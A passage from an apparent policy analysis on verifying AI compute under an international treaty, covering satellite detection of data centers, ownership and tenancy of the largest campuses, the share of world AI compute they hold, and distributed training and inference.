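The other case is Colossus 1, xAI's first site in Memphis. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a flight commissioned to inspect the site showed 35 in the spring of 2025. The Federation thinks a satellite could also have revealed the violation. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. In October, when the company had permission for 15 permanent turbines, a satellite image showed 12.

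A similar dispute followed over the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Campaigners who sued xAI in April 2026 believed there were 33. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Some of the difference may come from turbines arriving between the counts, but anyone estimating the site's power supply would still have had three very different numbers to start from.

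These cases support using images to check a declaration. They are weaker evidence that images could find an undeclared site, because the locations were already known. The Federation considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations are unknown. A government with a secret campus would also avoid the press releases and public permits that usually lead researchers to a site.

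Still, a secret gigawatt campus would need as much power as a large city and cooling equipment that would be very hard to hide. Intelligence agencies have better satellites than the commercial ones Epoch AI uses, and they can search a whole country repeatedly. They would likely find a site of that size, probably during construction.

### Smaller sites are harder to see

The physical signs of a data center are smaller when it has fewer chips. The table below assumes 1.4 kilowatts per H100, and its last column gives judgments based on power and size, not measured detection rates.

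| H100s at the site | Power | Where they might fit | Chance of finding them from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | A campus or several large buildings | High |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | Part of a commercial data center | Fair for the building, poor for its contents |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Part of one hall | Low |
| Fewer than 100 | Less than 0.14 MW | Three or four racks | Close to none |

Epoch AI generally tracks sites that will use at least 100 megawatts when finished, and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. The Federation mainly applies its method to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller data centers may be in existing offices or factories. The invented building would fall below both limits. Even if researchers found it, they couldn't tell from its cooling that only about a sixth of its power goes to H100s.

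In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched a satellite that measures heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters, which might show whether a building is operating. But disks and accelerators both give off heat, so it would still be hard to tell what a shared building contains.

For smaller clusters, inspectors would need other evidence. Scher and colleagues would combine supply chain records, mandatory reports and monitoring of electricity use with intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

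### Who owns and rents the largest campuses

The largest campuses have far fewer companies on site than the hypothetical building, where five tenants have H100s. The power figures below come from Epoch AI's latest list, and the owners and users from its records on each site.

| Campus | IT power (MW) | Owner of the chips | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
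| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 340 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |

One company owns the accelerators at each campus, so a state could get a complete count from a single report, which is an advantage over colocation.

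However, the owner is often not the user. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe built the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so even a dedicated campus can involve several companies. Colossus 2 has three users, including Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Microsoft shares Fairwater Atlanta with OpenAI. How the users divide a campus between them is often secret.

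Users can also change without any new construction. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of the site's computing power, although SpaceXAI still owns the chips. The site had been a poor fit for xAI's training because it mixes several generations of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses it for inference, or running finished models. A declaration that named only the owner would have stayed the same, even though another company had started using all the chips for a different purpose.

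For some very large sites, outsiders can't identify even the owner of the chips. In June, Epoch AI expected a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach about 3.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027, more than twice what Colossus 2 has now. The data center company QTS is building it, but Epoch AI listed neither an owner nor a user for the chips. It also listed neither for DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, which it ranked fifth in the world by power in an earlier version of its list. QTS and DayOne both lease data centers to other companies, so the knowledge needed for declarations from these sites would be split between operator and tenant, as in ordinary colocation.

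### A campus can be a patchwork

Meta's Prometheus is less of a single fenced site than the table suggests. beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's description of it as a combination of weatherproof tents, colocation facilities and traditional Meta buildings. While looking for one part of Prometheus in a New Albany business park, Epoch AI's researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

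Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they have the same hardware owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, even if they aren't on the same network. This works for a database, but in a treaty the same definition would put miles of public road and other companies' property inside the site boundary. For a patchwork campus, the state would instead have to declare each building or leased hall separately and add up the chips under one owner, as it would for a cloud region.

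### One main use, defined broadly

The large campuses have one main use if all AI work counts as a single use. But that work includes training new models, answering users' questions and choosing which advertisements to show them, and an agreement might restrict only training.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a rough idea of the mix at two large owners. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's Gemini models. At Meta, third-party estimates from mid-2025 put the split at about half frontier AI and half recommender systems, although Meta has since moved toward frontier AI.

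These are company totals, and the split at a particular campus can be harder to learn. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists 199,000 H100-equivalents at that site but marks its user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Epoch AI's computing figures cover only AI chips, so a campus on its list may also hold ordinary servers. Inspectors would still have to tell permitted AI work from forbidden training, as in any dedicated facility.

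### How much of the world's AI computing is in these campuses

Epoch AI estimates its own coverage by dividing the computing power at the sites it tracks by the amount operating worldwide. It estimates the world total from chip sales and assumes that chips take about three months to install. For 31 March 2026, the calculation was:

5.2 million H100-equivalents ÷ 20.2 million ≈ 26%

The group has since added many sites. Its estimate was 44% in September, with 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December, with thirteen more sites, the estimate was 46%, with a 90% chance that the true share is between 30% and 79%. The increase was only two percentage points partly because companies were also installing chips in places that Epoch AI doesn't track.

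The share in gigawatt campuses is much smaller. Multiplying a group's share of the tracked power by 46% gives an estimate, assuming the group's share of computing is about the same as its share of power. The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in Epoch AI's coverage.

| Sites | IT power | Share of tracked power | Estimated share of world AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two above 1 gigawatt | 2,283 MW | 15% | 7% (4–11%) |
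| The five largest | 4,419 MW | 28% | 13% (8–22%) |
| All 99 | 15,700 MW | 100% | 46% (30–79%) |

A second calculation gives a similar answer for the five largest sites. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that computing capacity has recently grown by a factor of 2.6 a year. That implies about 38 million by late November 2026. The five sites together have 4.85 million, or 13% of that total. Both calculations depend on Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, so their agreement shows only that its figures are consistent with each other.

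More than half of the world's AI computing is probably outside the 99 sites. Some of it may be in large campuses that Epoch AI has missed, especially outside the United States, or in older data centers, which Epoch AI mostly leaves out. Much of the rest is probably in leased halls and ordinary cloud regions. Researchers at Oxford University found accelerators in 132 of 225 cloud regions, or 59%. Their count shows how widely cloud companies have spread accelerators, but a region with a few dozen counts the same as one with 50,000.

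It would take more than 4,000 buildings like the hypothetical one to hold the missing 54%. The real number of sites must be lower because some are much larger, but none of these sites would appear on a list of gigawatt campuses.

A list of owners would cover more computing power than a list of sites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If those five companies declared every accelerator they control, including those in cloud regions and leased halls, the declarations would cover about ten times as much computing power as the two gigawatt campuses contain. Inspectors would have many more places to visit, but they would know the locations.

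### Gigawatt sites are mostly American

The five largest sites are all in the United States. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 when Epoch AI compared them in November. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

A treaty that covered only campuses above a gigawatt would therefore require the United States to declare two sites and might require China to declare none. The United States would learn nothing from that exchange, and China would learn little, because most of the information in the American declaration is already on Epoch AI's website. A lower threshold would cover Chinese sites, but also the smaller and shared buildings that the campus approach was supposed to avoid.

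### Which computing power matters

Whether the campuses hold the computing that matters depends on what an agreement restricts. The times below assume, as Scher and colleagues do, that chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed. The first column of times is for 10²⁴ operations, the level at which their draft bans new training, and 10²⁷ is a thousand times higher.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
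|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 11 minutes | 8 days |
| A site of about 140 megawatts | 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 117 days |
| Cloud company in the invented building | 4,096 | 2.9 days | 7.8 years |

If an agreement banned only runs above 10²⁷ operations, the cloud company would matter little by itself, and a list of large campuses would cover most single sites that could break the rule. Under the draft's limit, the cloud company could break the rule in a few days. Colossus 2 could do so in about 19 hours with 1% of its chips, and the extra power use would be indistinguishable from the site's normal variation. The draft's limit therefore requires inspectors to find small clusters and closely monitor activity inside large ones.

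Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used about 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. With the AI labs of Google and Meta included, the share was probably still under half. These estimates are tentative, but they suggest that campuses hold a larger share of the leading developers' computing than of the world's. Anthropic, for example, uses most or part of several of the largest sites. This concentration makes accounting easier if the main worry is today's leading developers, but it helps little with a government that rents or takes over chips that now run recommender systems.

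### Training one model at several sites

A list of large campuses would also miss a cluster made of several smaller sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI said that training across several campuses was uncommon, though developers had demonstrated it at smaller scales than the leading models. Google used chips in several data centers to train Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, but those data centers may have been close enough together for Epoch AI to count them as one site.

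Slow connections are still the main difficulty in training a model across campuses. Suppose two campuses are training a trillion-parameter model and exchange 2,000 gigabytes of updates after every 10-second training step. Over a 100 Gbit/s link, each exchange would take 160 seconds, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. There are two ways to avoid this delay.

The owner can buy a faster connection. At 10,000 Gbit/s, the transfer takes 1.6 seconds. A connection like that needs many optical fibers and expensive equipment at both ends, so inspectors at either campus would have a good chance of noticing it.

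The owner can also have the campuses exchange changes to the model less often. If each campus trains alone for 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds, between exchanges, a 160-second transfer adds about 3% to the total time. The model may learn less from each step, and researchers haven't shown how well this works for the largest models. But an ordinary data center connection would be fast enough and wouldn't look suspicious.

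About 30 buildings like the hypothetical one would have a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2. At the same 8-bit speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about eight days if they lost no time to communication. Coordinating so many sites would be slower and less reliable than using one campus, so a company free to choose would build the campus. A state would accept the inefficiency only if it had something to hide, and a treaty that counted only large campuses would give it a reason to spread its computing across smaller sites.

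### Running models needs less concentration

Inference is much easier to spread out than training. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. Sixteen H100s, the most that could go undeclared under the draft by Scher and colleagues, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and could hold a copy. Each copy can answer its own users without exchanging data with the others. The cloud company in the invented building could run 256 copies on its 4,096 H100s, and spreading them across 256 towns would make little difference.

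Over a year, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6 times, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Developers use these agents to build new models. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Spending is only a rough guide to the number of chips involved, but this growth suggests that chips running finished models now contribute directly to AI research.

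This weakens the case for looking only at training campuses. The largest sites remain the most important to inspect if the danger comes from creating a more capable model, because small clusters can't easily train one. But if the danger comes from running thousands of copies of an existing model, smaller sites matter almost as much per chip as the largest ones, because someone who steals or downloads a capable model doesn't need a gigawatt of power to use it.

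None of this has yet replaced large campuses. Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest site has doubled about every seven months, faster than the world total has grown. The largest site's share of the world's AI computing has risen from about 3% at the end of 2025 to about 4% now. Developers plan at least five sites above 1.5 gigawatts by the end of 2028, but most new chips still go elsewhere.

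### What a list of campuses could do

The strongest claim behind the campus approach is that outsiders can find the sites. They can find most sites of 100 megawatts or more and estimate their power well enough to notice if a state leaves one out of its declaration. The claim that each campus has one operator also mostly holds because one company usually owns all the chips, but leased campuses such as Cedar Rapids could become important exceptions. The claim that each campus has a single use holds only if all AI work counts as one use. The claim that the campuses hold most of the relevant computing is false for gigawatt sites, which have about 7% of the world's total, and uncertain even for all 99 tracked sites.

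A list of campuses would therefore work best as the first stage of a declaration. States could submit it within days, and other governments could compare it with satellite images before inspections began. The owners of those campuses could then declare the accelerators they control elsewhere. Amazon's report, for instance, would begin with New Carlisle but would also have to include its cloud regions.
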